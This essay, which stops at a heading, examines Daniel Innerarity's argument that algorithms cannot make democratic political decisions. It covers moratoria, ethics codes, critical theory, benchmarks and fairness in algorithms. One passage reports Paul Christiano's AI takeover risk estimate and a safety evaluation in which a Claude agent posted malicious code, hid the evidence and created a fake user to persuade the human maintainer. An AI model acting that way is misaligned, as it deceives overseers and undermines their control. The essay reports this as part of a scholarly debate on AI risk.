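# Daniel Innerarity's thesis that democracy cannot be automated

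## The thesis and the call for a critical theory of AI

Daniel Innerarity is a Spanish political philosopher who studies how artificial intelligence affects democratic government. He argues that algorithms can help govern a society but cannot decide for it what it wants. Software may forecast how many hospital beds a region will need next winter. But the data do not determine whether the region should spend its money on hospitals or schools, and the people who must live with that decision have a claim to make it.

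"Democracy cannot be automated" is a summary of Innerarity's position, not a quotation, and his own wording varies in strength. In the abstract of *Governance of Algorithms* (2025), he calls it unlikely that algorithms could take over the whole political process with the efficiency sometimes promised for them and the legitimacy they would need. Better machines could prove that forecast wrong. He makes a stronger claim in his main book on the subject, where he titles a section "La inevitabilidad de decidir" (the inevitability of deciding). If deciding is inevitable, no machine could change that, and he mostly argues for this stronger claim.

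Innerarity is a professor of political and social philosophy and an Ikerbasque (Basque science foundation) researcher at the University of the Basque Country, and he directs the Institute of Democratic Governance. The profile *Daniel Innerarity* in IDEES, a Catalan journal, lists earlier books on complex democracy (2019) and the "society of ignorance" (2022), two themes that return in his work on AI. He developed this work at the European University Institute in Florence, where he has held a chair in Artificial Intelligence and Democracy. The institute dates the programme to 2021–2025, lists the Spanish government and the EU's recovery fund as its funders, and describes its fundamental question as the place of political decisions in an algorithmic democracy.

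The same question recurs throughout *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (2025), "A Critical Theory of Artificial Intelligence". The book won the Eugenio Trías Essay Prize in November 2024, four months before publication. According to America Reads Spanish's *Daniel Innerarity wins the Eugenio Trías essay prize*, the jury liked that it avoided "catastrophic" positions. Innerarity wrote most of it during his Florence years and finished it at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, the home of the Frankfurt School. He worked there in Theodor Adorno's old office and often wondered what critical theory Adorno would have written about AI. The first part of the book covers intelligence, art, data and prediction, the second covers automation and transparency, and the third covers political philosophy, including control, governance, parliament and democracy. The conclusion deals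 with the future of democracy in the digital age, and a further book, *El futuro de la democracia* (2026), has nearly the same title as that conclusion.

### Bureaucracy, and what algorithms add to it

Innerarity writes that the aspiration to automate has always been part of political organisation. A family or a tribe can get by on spontaneous adaptation. Once a society is too large to take in at a glance and its members' interests conflict, somebody has to count, plan and set procedures, and for him this is where politics properly begins. Drawing on the historian Jon Agar, who traces the roots of the computer to public administration, he argues that the discipline of calculation grew out of governing. This reverses the current question of whether politics will survive computing.

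The main philosopher Innerarity cites here is Thomas Hobbes, who described the state as an automaton and an "artificial man". Hobbes also thought of reasoning as computation, and the philosopher John Haugeland called him the grandfather of AI for both ideas. Later, between 1820 and 1840, governments counted and classified so intensively that Ian Hacking, a historian of probability, wrote of an avalanche of printed numbers. Sociologists since Max Weber have seen the same drive to rationalise in the bureaucratic state as in the industrial firm. Bureaucracy was supposed to do what algorithms are supposed to do now, which is to neutralise officials' prejudices through exact procedures. Innerarity's *Governance of Algorithms* reminds readers who find standardised decisions inhuman that the purpose of such procedures was to reduce human intervention.

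Algorithmic governance continues this history. In *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, an interview with the Open University of Catalonia (UOC), Innerarity defines it as political decision-making through algorithms, meant to manage levels of complexity that are beyond humans. Innerarity (2024) writes in *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica* that it becomes necessary once there are more actors and factors than individuals or a central authority can handle. Given this history, he can't simply reject automation as foreign to democracy, because he would have to reject most of the modern state too, so he has to explain how algorithmic governance differs from earlier automation.

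An official who consults a statistical table is using an instrument. Part of Innerarity's answer is that today's systems instead follow, "up to a point", a logic of replacement, in which people give up the decision and machines reach results that nobody can fully predict. Devices built to make the world calculable thus introduce unpredictability of their own.

The other part concerns responsibility. In a representative democracy, all power comes from the people and passes down a chain. Voters elect a parliament, parliament makes a law, a ministry applies it, and somebody answers for what happens at each link. A program with fixed rules can fit into that chain because a person wrote the rules and another person can approve them. A system that learns is harder to fit in, because the way it processes data changes during learning and it may end up applying a rule that nobody wrote. Innerarity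 concedes in the UOC interview that old-fashioned offices were opaque too, but one could ask a bureaucrat for an explanation and might get one, whereas these machines would struggle to explain their decisions.

His example is a Dutch benefits system. An algorithm mistook an error by migrants with a poor command of the language for fraud, and the system rejected their application. A human, he says, would have understood at once. The case supports his worry about misjudgement better than his claim about responsibility. Some public body chose that software and acted on its results, and citizens can hold that body to account. But there may be no one who can explain why the system flagged one applicant and not another. That is a serious loss, but it seems to support stricter rules on which systems a government may use, and it doesn't yet show that a machine could never make the decision.

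### Why he rejects a moratorium

Innerarity compares three responses to the transfer of decisions to machines: pausing the technology, binding it to ethical codes, and examining it through political critique. In 2023, scientists and technology executives reacted to ChatGPT by calling, in an open letter, for a six-month pause in AI development.

Many of Innerarity's objections to a pause are practical. States are competing over technology and will not agree on rules that bind everyone, and dominant firms have no reason to slow down voluntarily. A pause would also benefit companies unevenly. It might help those that had fallen behind, and it would certainly favour those that already owned large language models. It is also unclear whether a pause should apply to research or to its application, and whether it should cover every field, including medicine and energy saving. Much basic research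 serves several areas at once, so nobody could cleanly separate what should stop from what should continue.

He gives most weight to the possibility that a pause would increase the dangers. Work could continue in secret, making a fairly open field harder to inspect. A pause would also delay better systems, which has its own drawbacks. He also finds the letter incoherent, because he doubts that six months could neutralise so grave a threat. Legislation takes far longer, and by his count the EU's AI Act took four years to pass. To describe the alternative, he borrows the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their ship on the open sea because they cannot bring it into port.

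Innerarity cites Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865 as a historical warning. The act limited cars to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of each one. Safer cars and better traffic rules later gave people control without holding vehicles to walking pace. The comparison supports his argument only if people can correct mistakes with AI just as gradually, which those who want a pause deny.

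The practical objections rest on Innerarity's view that human intelligence is under less threat than alarmed observers suppose. He writes that calls for a moratorium suggest "completely exaggerated" capabilities and distract from existing problems such as discrimination and disinformation. The letter's one merit, he grants, was that it made a wide public see that something important was at stake. In the UOC interview, he describes a "digital hysteria" that combines inflated hope with disproportionate panic, and he calls his book a sedative.

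Paul Christiano thinks the alarm is justified. He developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). By a takeover he means a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and people who wished to stop them could not (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). One of his examples was a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to complete its task and hid the evidence. It also created a second agent that posed as a user to persuade the human maintainer that the request was reasonable.

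Christiano also wants a pause, but not the one proposed in 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which might take six to twelve months. Otherwise a rival could steal the methods and get ahead just when a cautious developer wanted to slow down. Several of Innerarity's objections don't apply to this proposal, because it specifies what should stop, doesn't restrict medical applications, and lasts only until developers finish a task that they can complete. Innerarity's doubt that firms would be willing to pause still applies, and Christiano admits that few share his view.

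Events have gone against Innerarity's view of AI capabilities. He finished the book in November 2024, and two years later Christiano could point to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. Being good at mathematics does not mean that AI will take over, and the forecast of a takeover may be wrong. But a case against pausing AI can no longer rely on the claim that people who are alarmed overrate its capabilities. These events do less to weaken the thesis about democracy, because seizing control would not show that a system could make political decisions well.

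### Why he finds ethics codes insufficient

Innerarity writes that a moratorium would restrain AI too much, while ethics restrains it too little. Institutions have issued more and more guidelines for humane AI, and these have become more alike as they have become more emphatic. He doesn't dispute their values, but objects that they are meant to protect democracy but don't address how widespread automation changes what democracy is. That conceptual work has to come before the norms. The guidelines also tend to treat ethics as only a matter of how people use a technology, overlooking how its design and ownership already shape what people can do with it.

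Innerarity uses search engines as an example. A search service that is transparent and discriminates against nobody meets the usual ethical criteria, but one private company may still control much of the public's access to digital information. A fairness audit would not reveal this control, because finding it requires asking about power.

The example works well against codes of conduct, and Innerarity does limit his criticism to ethics "in the sense of codes of conduct". It is doubtful that it works against ethics as philosophers practise it. Adela Cortina, also a Spanish philosopher, gives ethics a much larger task in *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?* (2024). She builds on communicative reason, the capacity of people to reach an understanding through truthful speech, and contrasts it with strategic reason, which treats others as means to an end. She too draws on the Frankfurt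 School, whose first generation described an "eclipse of reason" in public life. In her account, a second eclipse is under way, as decisions speed up and nobody has time to check whether a message is genuine. She warns that people who adopt the solutions of algorithms without reflection give up their freedom. Her worry is very close to Innerarity's, and she reaches it from within ethics.

An ethics of this kind has room for the search-engine case, since a firm that controls what people can find also affects the conditions under which they come to an understanding. Innerarity could answer with his claim that ethics has come to cover so much that it treats politics as one of its branches. He says this deprives us of a second point of view, because not everything can be analysed in terms of good and bad. The disagreement is partly over words, since both sides want citizens to ask who holds power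 over information. It becomes substantial when people of good will reason truthfully together and still want incompatible things. Innerarity would call the remaining choice a political decision, and he would not expect a better ethics to settle it.

### Critique, and the question of ownership

Innerarity chooses critical theory, the tradition of the Frankfurt School, whose theorists study the social conditions that make an arrangement look natural and ask how it could be different. From *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, by Max Horkheimer and Adorno, he takes the phrase about making the world calculable, and he applies it to the belief of digital elites that every crisis is a technical problem that mathematics will solve. He also adopts Horkheimer's motto for critical theory, "it need not be so". Critique in this sense means investigating the structures that allow or prevent good behaviour, rather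 than exhorting people to behave well. A critical theorist of AI asks what kind of legitimacy a regulation has before asking how to regulate, and what transparency means before demanding more of it.

Earlier critical theorists understood ideology as something barely visible or deliberately hidden that kept an order in place. Innerarity keeps the term, but writes that the ideology of algorithmic reason consists less in deliberate concealment than in unreflectiveness. People stop asking what sort of rationality these systems embody and come to think that no other exists. The technology encourages this because it handles complexity efficiently and leaves little room for anyone to step in and reflect. A leak or a disclosure law might end concealment, but a government could publish all its software and still never ask whether software should do the task.

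Innerarity adds his own condition that critics must understand the technology in its full complexity. This is why he dislikes words like "impact" and "disruption", which present digitalisation as something that happens to society from outside. He would rather treat it as a reflection of changes within society. He hopes to reach an idea of control in which people still steer these systems but don't supervise them so tightly that they stop being useful.

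Marxist writers on AI would say that Innerarity starts in the wrong place. In the El Salto interview *Matteo Pasquinelli* (2024), the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli says that the problem of AI has to do with monopolies, not intelligence. He argues that AI imitates the intelligence of labour and social relations, not that of a biological brain. On this view, unreflectiveness itself needs explaining, and part of the explanation may be that the companies that own the systems profit when nobody questions them. Marxists have long made a similar complaint that the Frankfurt School drifted away from the criticism of capitalism.

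Innerarity does take ownership into account. The search-engine example concerns a private concentration of power, and he holds that the commercial and organisational power that has gathered around the concept of big data is more decisive than the quantity of data. In an interview with Silverio (2025) for the magazine Ethic, he describes the relation between humans and machines as an interaction whose asymmetries bring domination and exclusion, and accuses Elon Musk and Peter Thiel of promoting the idea that democratic procedures cannot solve the world's great problems.

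These remarks only partly answer the question. When Silverio asks what social contract would keep societies from sliding into "techno-feudalism", Innerarity replies that machines replace tasks more than whole jobs, and that people could have less work, better distributed, if societies manage the conflicts along the way through democratic debate. He does not say who should own the machines. He also tells Silverio that the old debate between left and right has given way to one between haste and deliberation. A Marxist has little reason to accept that, since the firms in the greatest hurry also own the models.

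## Why he holds that machines cannot make political decisions well

Innerarity expects machines to make poor political decisions, whoever owns them. He gives his reasons in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023), where he disputes the common assumption that AI could replace democracy once it had better data and more computing power. He submitted the article to *AI & Society* in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and reused its section headings in chapter 14 of the book.

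Innerarity uses "impossible" to mean that machines cannot make political decisions well. He accepts that a takeover "can happen, but not because it is epistemically better". It would be an inappropriate substitution, in which a society gives machines tasks they are not fully competent to perform and gets bad decisions on the central questions of politics. He presents this as a limit on what AI can do, separate from any moral rule about what it should do. He therefore thinks that both the fear and the hope of such a takeover are exaggerated.

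He doesn't keep strictly to competence. The losses he predicts are losses of effectiveness "or legitimacy", and a lack of legitimacy is a moral and political fault that even a very competent ruler can have. An argument about knowledge has to show that the decisions themselves would be worse. Read that way, it has four premises:

1. Political decisions in the strict sense arise where people dispute the aims and the evidence does not settle the matter.
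2. Algorithms handle only problems that somebody has already defined and coded, and they lose context.
3. This limit belongs to the technology itself, whatever its stage of development.
4. Human beings decide comparatively well when a situation is ambiguous.

If all four premises are true, a society that automates its political decisions replaces a better decision-maker with a worse one, and technical progress will never change that. Without premise 3, the conclusion holds only for existing machines.

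Direct replies to the article are hard to find. Greblo (2025), in *Intelligenza politica e intelligenza artificiale*, starts from almost the same description as Innerarity of those who fear or hope that algorithms will replace democracy. The evidence most relevant to the article's premises comes from computer scientists who were not writing about Innerarity.

### Disputed aims and unsettled evidence

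For Innerarity, a decision is political when the best option is still unclear after long deliberation and all the available analysis. He traces this to the ambiguity and contingency of political life.

A situation is ambiguous when people can reasonably interpret it, or their aim in it, in more than one way. Suppose a coastal village floods more often every decade. Engineers may see a need for a sea wall, housing officials may see a reason to move people inland, and the villagers may think the state owes them for neglecting the coast. A better forecast of the sea level would reduce uncertainty about the water, but it wouldn't settle which of these problems to solve. Innerarity says that much political argument is about how to define the problem rather than how to carry out a solution.

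Contingency is the fact that social arrangements could be otherwise and that people can change them. A retirement age of 65 may seem fixed to someone about to reach it, but a parliament chose it and a later one can change it. Innerarity writes that people who are aware of contingency see their political circumstances as a product of history rather than as destiny.

Democratic indeterminacy means that democracies build this openness into their institutions, so that citizens can always contest and revise both outcomes and aims. Innerarity draws on the political scientist Adam Przeworski's idea that democracy is organised uncertainty. In an election, everyone knows in advance who may vote, how officials will count the votes and when the winner takes office. But nobody can be sure who will win, and a government that loses can compete again next time.

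He concludes that "democracy exists because of not knowing". Nobody knows for certain what a society ought to do, so a society needs opposition, free criticism and changes of government to expose and undo its mistakes, and laypeople have the last word over experts. If somebody did know, there would be a case for putting that person in charge.

Innerarity tends to conflate two kinds of not knowing. People may not yet know a fact, such as how high the sea will be in 2060, or they may want incompatible things for their village, in which case there is no fact to find. AI may reduce ignorance of facts, and if democracy were justified only by that ignorance, every improvement in forecasting would weaken the case for it. Disagreement about aims is a firmer basis for democracy, because more information does not necessarily resolve it.

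Premise 1 is hard to deny. Innerarity accepts that evidence sometimes settles a controversy, and his argument requires only that it sometimes doesn't. Even Ognjen Arandjelović, who argues for replacing democratic systems in *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, grants that science cannot determine how to weigh the cost of building materials against the safety of future residents.

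But if the evidence leaves a decision open, it is unclear in what sense a machine's choice would be worse than a parliament's. Innerarity's best answer is his remark that pluralism, limits on concentrated power and the review of agreements are "first and foremost, epistemological strategies". People can still handle an open question badly, by overlooking a reasonable way of reading it or by closing it so firmly that nobody can correct the decision later. A program that treated the village's future purely as a cost calculation would fail in this way, even if no other option was the correct one. The argument therefore works only if machines are bad at noticing that a question is in dispute and at keeping it open.

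### If-then rules, context and the frame problem

Innerarity grants that algorithms are excellent tools for problems that involve a lot of data or require precise measurement, but he has doubts about how they reason. He describes them as decision trees built from "if… then" rules, such as a rule that if an applicant's income is below a threshold, then the program grants the benefit. A program can apply this rule correctly in every case without checking whether it makes sense for a particular applicant. Programmers must first sort the world into categories, which leaves out whatever is vague. He adds that even algorithms that work with probabilities end in binary answers, because computers can process nothing else. They also carry data from one context into another, as when somebody uses records of impulsive purchases to infer what people want from politics.

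He supports this with the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 when they tried to represent actions in formal logic. If a robot moves a box to another room, a programmer can write a rule that the box's position changes. But the robot must also work out that the box's colour and the number of windows stay the same, and a programmer could never finish writing rules for everything that stays the same. Philosophers later widened this into the problem of how a reasoner finds the few relevant facts without first checking all the others.

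Innerarity uses the wider version. A program might have to choose which rural hospital to close by comparing travel times and costs per patient. One of the hospitals may be the only large employer in its valley. If nobody put that fact into the program, the program cannot identify it as relevant. In a democracy, any citizen can raise it, and Innerarity thinks this readiness to deal with the unforeseen separates politics from administration.

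All this describes programs with hand-written rules quite well, and a government that runs its benefits office on such a program should take it seriously. But it describes current language models poorly. A language model learns by adjusting a vast number of numerical weights as it predicts text, and nobody writes a rule for each subject. If an official asks a current model what might go wrong when a rural hospital closes, it can mention jobs even though nobody coded the connection. The argument from binary logic also rests on a confusion between the form in which a computer stores something and its content. An ambiguous poem stored as zeros and ones is as ambiguous as it was on paper.

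He also says that a child can recognise a cat after seeing only two images, whereas a machine needs an enormous number. This was a fair comparison with image classifiers trained from scratch, but a model that has already learned from a large collection of images can often learn a new category from a few examples. The child, too, has already spent a year or more looking at the world. Besides, the example concerns how quickly a system learns, and a system that learns slowly may still decide well afterwards.

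Innerarity has kept to the premise since the book appeared. In the UOC interview, he says that humans have common sense, by which he means they can grasp a context and fill in missing information, while for machines "everything has to be spelled out". Researchers have since tested a similar claim.

### What current AI does with loosely specified work

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects from start to finish. They collected 240 past projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished product, which took a median of 11.5 hours to make. An agent receives the brief and the files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at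 least equal to the professional's. The researchers found that detailed scoring checklists were often inadequate for this, because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards that nobody had written down.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported that the top rate had reached 16.1% by July 2026. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports 41.3% for a model released that November. The model still fails on more than half of the projects, but such a large rise in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines need everything spelled out.

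*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a skill closer to judgement, the ability to decide which experiment to try next when nobody knows what will work. Its eight open-ended problems in AI research include choosing the data for training a language model. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, runs the experiments so that programming skill doesn't distort the comparison. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each was the standard. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

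In a variation that bears directly on premise 2, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method for four of the problems and told the models only that a hidden score existed. The two models they tried were roughly half as efficient under this condition, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. In almost every run, the models made their own tests of success. Claude Opus 5.0 often built them from public data that matched its guess about what the hidden score would cover. A system that could handle only fully defined problems could not have proceeded without the scoring method.

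In the same study, none of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the result doesn't show a human advantage.

Neither benchmark measures political judgement. In the freelance projects, the brief states the aim and contains enough information to finish the job, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects requiring human interaction. In TasteVal, the researchers chose the problems and a score ranked the answers, even when the models couldn't see it. Jaffe and Sherburn list as a limitation that their study does not test the ability to pick problems worth solving. A parliament debating the flooded village has nobody above it to supply a brief and no score to rank its decisions.

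It may be difficult to build a better benchmark. Researchers at Anthropic made a test with a similar name, TASTE, from 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety research. Experts often disagree about such proposals, so the researchers looked for cases where people agreed and scored models by how well they matched the human verdict. Even then, they estimated that human researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time. A method like this excludes the deepest disagreements, which are the cases Innerarity calls political.

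Premise 2 is therefore false as he states it. AI systems may still do badly when the people affected dispute the aim, but these benchmarks neither confirm nor refute that narrower claim.

### Whether the limit could be permanent

Innerarity says that algorithms are unsuited to some political functions "whatever [their] evolutionary state". In the abstract of his 2024 article on algorithmic governance, he concludes that human decision-making is inevitable "in any technological environment". To support these claims, he needs an argument that also applies to systems nobody has built yet.

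Most of Innerarity's arguments apply to only one kind of program. If-then rules are one way of writing software, and the frame problem arose for systems that reason from explicit logical statements. Systems that learn may also miss what is relevant, but this would need separate evidence, as would the claim that no amount of training could fix it. His point that every model simplifies, and so leaves out some context, does apply to all machines. It doesn't show that they are worse than people, though, because statutes, censuses and official forms also simplify, as do ministers with little time to read a file.

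His idea that deciding is inevitable looks more promising, but it shows only that calculation cannot remove the need for a decision. When the reasons don't settle which option to take, no calculation can show which one is right, and somebody still has to choose. It doesn't follow that only a human can choose, since a machine can also pick one of the remaining options. The article is also less firm on this point than its title. Innerarity writes that there does not seem to be "currently" a mechanism that frees people from having to decide, which leaves open the possibility of a later one.

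John Wihbey gives a different reason for a limit in a paper on journalism, content moderation and polling, which is not a reply to Innerarity. He argues that AI systems learn from data about the human past, while democratic life often depends on tacit knowledge and on preferences that people have not yet revealed. A resident of the flooded village may discover only at a public meeting that she would rather leave than live behind a wall, and no archive contains that preference. This argument has the advantage of applying to systems that learn. A designer could respond by having the system question residents all the time, but then the residents would be taking part in politics again. Wihbey gives a lasting reason to keep asking people what they want, but it does not follow that a machine that had heard them all would reach a worse conclusion than their representatives.

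### How well people decide

Innerarity admits that humans have many biases, but he argues that these differ from the biases of algorithms and that each has a useful side. Many are heuristics, shortcuts that produce a workable answer from little information. For most of their history, humans had to survive where information was scarce, so they became good at deciding without much of it. They can now use machines to process data where data are plentiful and rely on their own judgement where data are scarce.

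This explains why people have shortcuts, but not how well the shortcuts work in a modern state. Someone who judges a danger by how easily examples come to mind will do well in a village where the examples are accidents he has seen, but may do badly in a country where television editors choose them. Innerarity also doesn't compare people and machines on the same ambiguous decision. TasteVal gives him a little support, because the strongest human participants were more careful about uncertainty in one respect. They first measured how much their results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. The best model was still more efficient overall.

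Arandjelović, who is not responding to Innerarity either, argues that good policy requires knowledge of history, statistics, economics and much else, and that most voters know too little about any one of these and may not realise how much this matters. He points out that nobody proposes a popular vote on whether to approve a drug. He doubts that better education would help much, and he favours a mixed constitution in which citizens decide some matters and qualified bodies decide others. He offers an argument, without data on how voters behave. The drug example is also consistent with Innerarity's view. Innerarity could agree that experts should judge whether a drug is safe and still hold that citizens should decide how much public money to spend on it. The two disagree about value choices, which Arandjelović thinks people need years of training to address rigorously. Training can help someone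 see the trade-offs in each option, but two well-trained people may still want different things for the village.

Innerarity gives a better defence in the UOC interview than in the article. He takes from Spinoza the idea that human beings are unlikely all to keep making the same mistake, and he describes democracy as an invention that makes this even less likely. This defence allows individual voters to be poor judges, provided that their errors differ and that an opposition is free to point them out. It also fits better with his claim that democracy exists because people are prone to error, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that they decide well. A government that used one AI model for everything would repeat that model's mistakes everywhere. However, it could use several models and have them criticise one another, and experiments would be needed to show whether their errors would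 differ as much as those of citizens.

### What is left without the claims about machines

If premises 2 and 3 fail, Innerarity can no longer claim that it is impossible for machines to make political decisions well, but he keeps premise 1. Greater intelligence does not make the villagers, the engineers and the treasury want the same thing. A very capable AI might describe the options better than any ministry, point out an interpretation of the problem that everyone had missed and recommend a course of action. Its recommendation would still be one view among several because, as Innerarity writes, "no opinion exhausts the possible interpretations of reality". People would need to be able to reject it or, if they accepted it, to reverse the decision later.

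As a fallback, he argues that even if algorithms could run the whole process, a democracy would still owe its ultimate legitimacy to popular authorisation. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes a similar argument. It acknowledges the appeal of an AI that might outsmart "flawed human beings" but still rejects replacing the vote, on the ground that legitimacy rests on informed consent to the rules by which power changes hands. This defence is much less vulnerable to technical progress than the argument from epistemic impossibility, but it is a different argument, since it would deny a machine the final decision for lack of popular authorisation, however well the machine decided.

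## Who sets the goals: preferences, fairness and consent

Another of Innerarity's arguments would hold even if machines reasoned better than people. Algorithms pursue goals that somebody has given them, and in a democracy citizens must choose those goals and be able to reconsider them. He makes this argument mainly in his 2024 article on algorithmic governance, whose headings match those of chapter 10 of the book, and in a 2023 article on fairness, which corresponds to chapter 12.

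### What algorithms may do, and what he reserves for politics

According to Innerarity, algorithmic governance attracts people because it promises both objectivity and subjectivity. The promise of objectivity is that software will assess policies without partisanship or favouritism. He sees value in this, since a government that can measure what a policy achieved can correct it sooner. But programs often reproduce the prejudices of the society that supplied their data. People also accept automated results too readily, as though a machine's decision needed no justification.

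Innerarity uses "subjectivity" to mean attention to what each person wants. Purchases, searches and sensors reveal people's wishes in great detail, and a government could use them to adapt health care, transport or energy to individuals. He worries that people would get what they want without reflecting on it. He distinguishes what people want from what they want to want. A woman may spend every evening on her phone and wish she didn't, but a system that learns only from what she does will offer her more of the same.

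Borrowing a list from the researchers Gianluca Misuraca and Colin van Noordt, Innerarity considers algorithms very useful for allocating resources, analysing large datasets, making up for a shortage of experts, predicting scenarios, handling repetitive procedures and summarising varied data. He leaves the choice of criteria and objectives to politics, because only a value judgement can settle it.

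Goals and means are hard to separate. Anyone who writes a program to allocate a health budget by number of patients has already assumed that a patient in a remote valley, who costs more to reach, has no claim to extra money. Innerarity partly concedes this, saying that people sometimes dispute what kind of optimisation is satisfactory and that ends and means affect each other.

He worries that optimisation can hide such choices, though he doesn't oppose optimisation itself. He criticises an "ideology of optimisation", the belief that a government which achieves its goals efficiently no longer needs to discuss them. He finds a harmless-sounding version of this belief in the common remark that it doesn't matter whether the left or the right governs so long as it manages well. Judging whether a government manages well requires some view of what it should achieve.

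### Assigning pupils to schools

Innerarity's main example is the system that assigns pupils to schools in New York City. It can give priority to the schools that families ask for or to a balanced social mix in each school. He thinks there are good reasons for both, and that the right compromise between them is also open to dispute.

Suppose a rich and a poor neighbourhood each have 100 pupils and a school with 100 places, and every family prefers its local school. If the software satisfies as many preferences as possible, all 200 families get their first choice and the schools don't mix. If the city reserves 30 places in each school for pupils from the other neighbourhood, 60 families lose their first choice. Software can calculate this trade-off for any number of reserved places, and it can find the 60 pupils with the shortest journeys. But the figures don't show how many disappointed families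 a given amount of mixing is worth.

A current language model could recommend a number, so Innerarity goes too far when he says that algorithms do little to help determine goals. But as with the flooded village, people would still have to be free to reject the recommendation.

He also cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who said that we can build a machine to do anything that can be done, but not one to determine whether something can be done. The comparison adds little, because von Neumann was describing a limit of logic, and New Yorkers would disagree about schools even without that limit.

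### Which kind of fairness

In *Justicia algorítmica y autodeterminación deliberativa*, Innerarity (2023) points out that people who agree that software should be fair may still want different things from it. He writes that algorithmic bias is sometimes easier to correct than human prejudice, and he doesn't assume that people are fairer than programs. But somebody has to decide what counts as bias. For example, quotas make outcomes more equal, while anonymous job applications aim at equal opportunity, and an employer may be unable to fully achieve both.

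Innerarity discusses COMPAS, a program used in the American justice system to estimate whether offenders will reoffend. Its defenders pointed out that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, whatever their race. Its critics objected that it put black people in the higher risk categories more often, and that its mistakes exposed them to harsher treatment.

Both sides could be right. Innerarity gives no figures, but an invented example shows how. A tool flags likely reoffenders in two groups of 100 people. In the first group 50 people would in fact reoffend, and in the second 20.

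| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who would reoffend | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Of these, people the tool flags | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Flags that are correct | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| People wrongly flagged among those who would not reoffend | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The tool finds the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. Yet a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to receive a wrong flag in the first group. Let p be the share of a group who would reoffend, s the share of those people whom the tool finds, and r the share of flags that are correct. The share of harmless people whom the tool wrongly flags is then:

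p/(1 − p) × s × (1 − r)/r

With s and r both at 0.8, the part after p/(1 − p) equals 0.2 in each group. But p/(1 − p) is 1 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, so the tool wrongly flags 20% of harmless people in the first group and 5% in the second. No designer can equalise all three measures as long as the groups reoffend at different rates and some flags are wrong. If the designer loosened the tool in the second group until it wrongly flagged 16 of the 80 harmless people there, the rate would be 20% in both groups. But the tool would still find only 16 reoffenders in the second group, so half of its flags there would be wrong.

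Which kind of equality matters depends partly on what a flag leads to. The reliability of flags may matter most when they bring an offer of help, but wrong flags look much worse if they keep people in prison. Innerarity's example of how a single measure can go badly wrong is a system that has to affect men and women equally. Because men reoffend more often, such a system would keep women in prison for longer.

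He calls this kind of conflict a digital variant of the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. This result differs from the one about flags, and it applies to parliaments as much as to software, so it is no reason to prefer a parliament. Innerarity has a better reason, which is that Arrow took people's rankings as given, but people may change theirs when they talk to each other.

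Innerarity also thinks politics needs some vagueness about goals. Council members can agree on "fair admissions" because they understand the phrase differently, but a program needs the goal stated as a number. This view fits poorly with his demand that citizens debate goals openly. A program that requires a council to state how many people it is willing to flag wrongly could expose a choice that judges used to make without noticing.

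### Why past behaviour is not a political will

A government might hope to avoid these arguments by working out what people want and giving it to them. In the UOC interview, Innerarity calls this a "democracy of recommendations", in which a system like Amazon's would infer what people "really" want from their digital footprints. He considers it more utopian than algorithmic governance, but says it wouldn't surprise him if people with technological power dreamed of imposing it.

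Behaviour is poor evidence of what someone wants politically. A man may drive to work every day and still vote for a tax on driving, because he would take the train if the city built a line. His driving reflects existing conditions, which he is voting to change. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, a report for UNESCO, Innerarity (2024) calls predictive algorithms "very conservative" because they assume that the future will repeat the past. He adds that citizens are not customers. Citizens can say whether a service satisfied them, as customers do, but they also have a say in what sort of society there should be.

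Preferences can also change when people learn what others want. A mother who asked for the local school may accept a longer bus ride after hearing from families across town, if everyone shares the burden. In the 2023 article, Innerarity objects that an algorithmic democracy would let people express wishes but not weigh them against other people's or revise them. He borrows Jean-Jacques Rousseau's distinction between the will of all, the sum of private wishes, and the general will, which concerns the good of the whole community. Recommendation systems can compute something like the will of all.

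Most elections, like recommendation systems, produce little deliberation. Innerarity admits in the UNESCO report that voters and politicians often fail to behave in the explicit, reflective way he describes. When the UOC interviewer asks whether deliberative democracy is a necessary fiction, he agrees that it is a fiction but says it helps to limit the mere adding up of interests. He also says he doesn't really know how to achieve it. He is therefore comparing recommendation systems with an ideal of discussion that real democracies seldom reach. This comparison shows what such systems lack, but it doesn't show that they would do worse than current elections.

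### Software that votes for citizens

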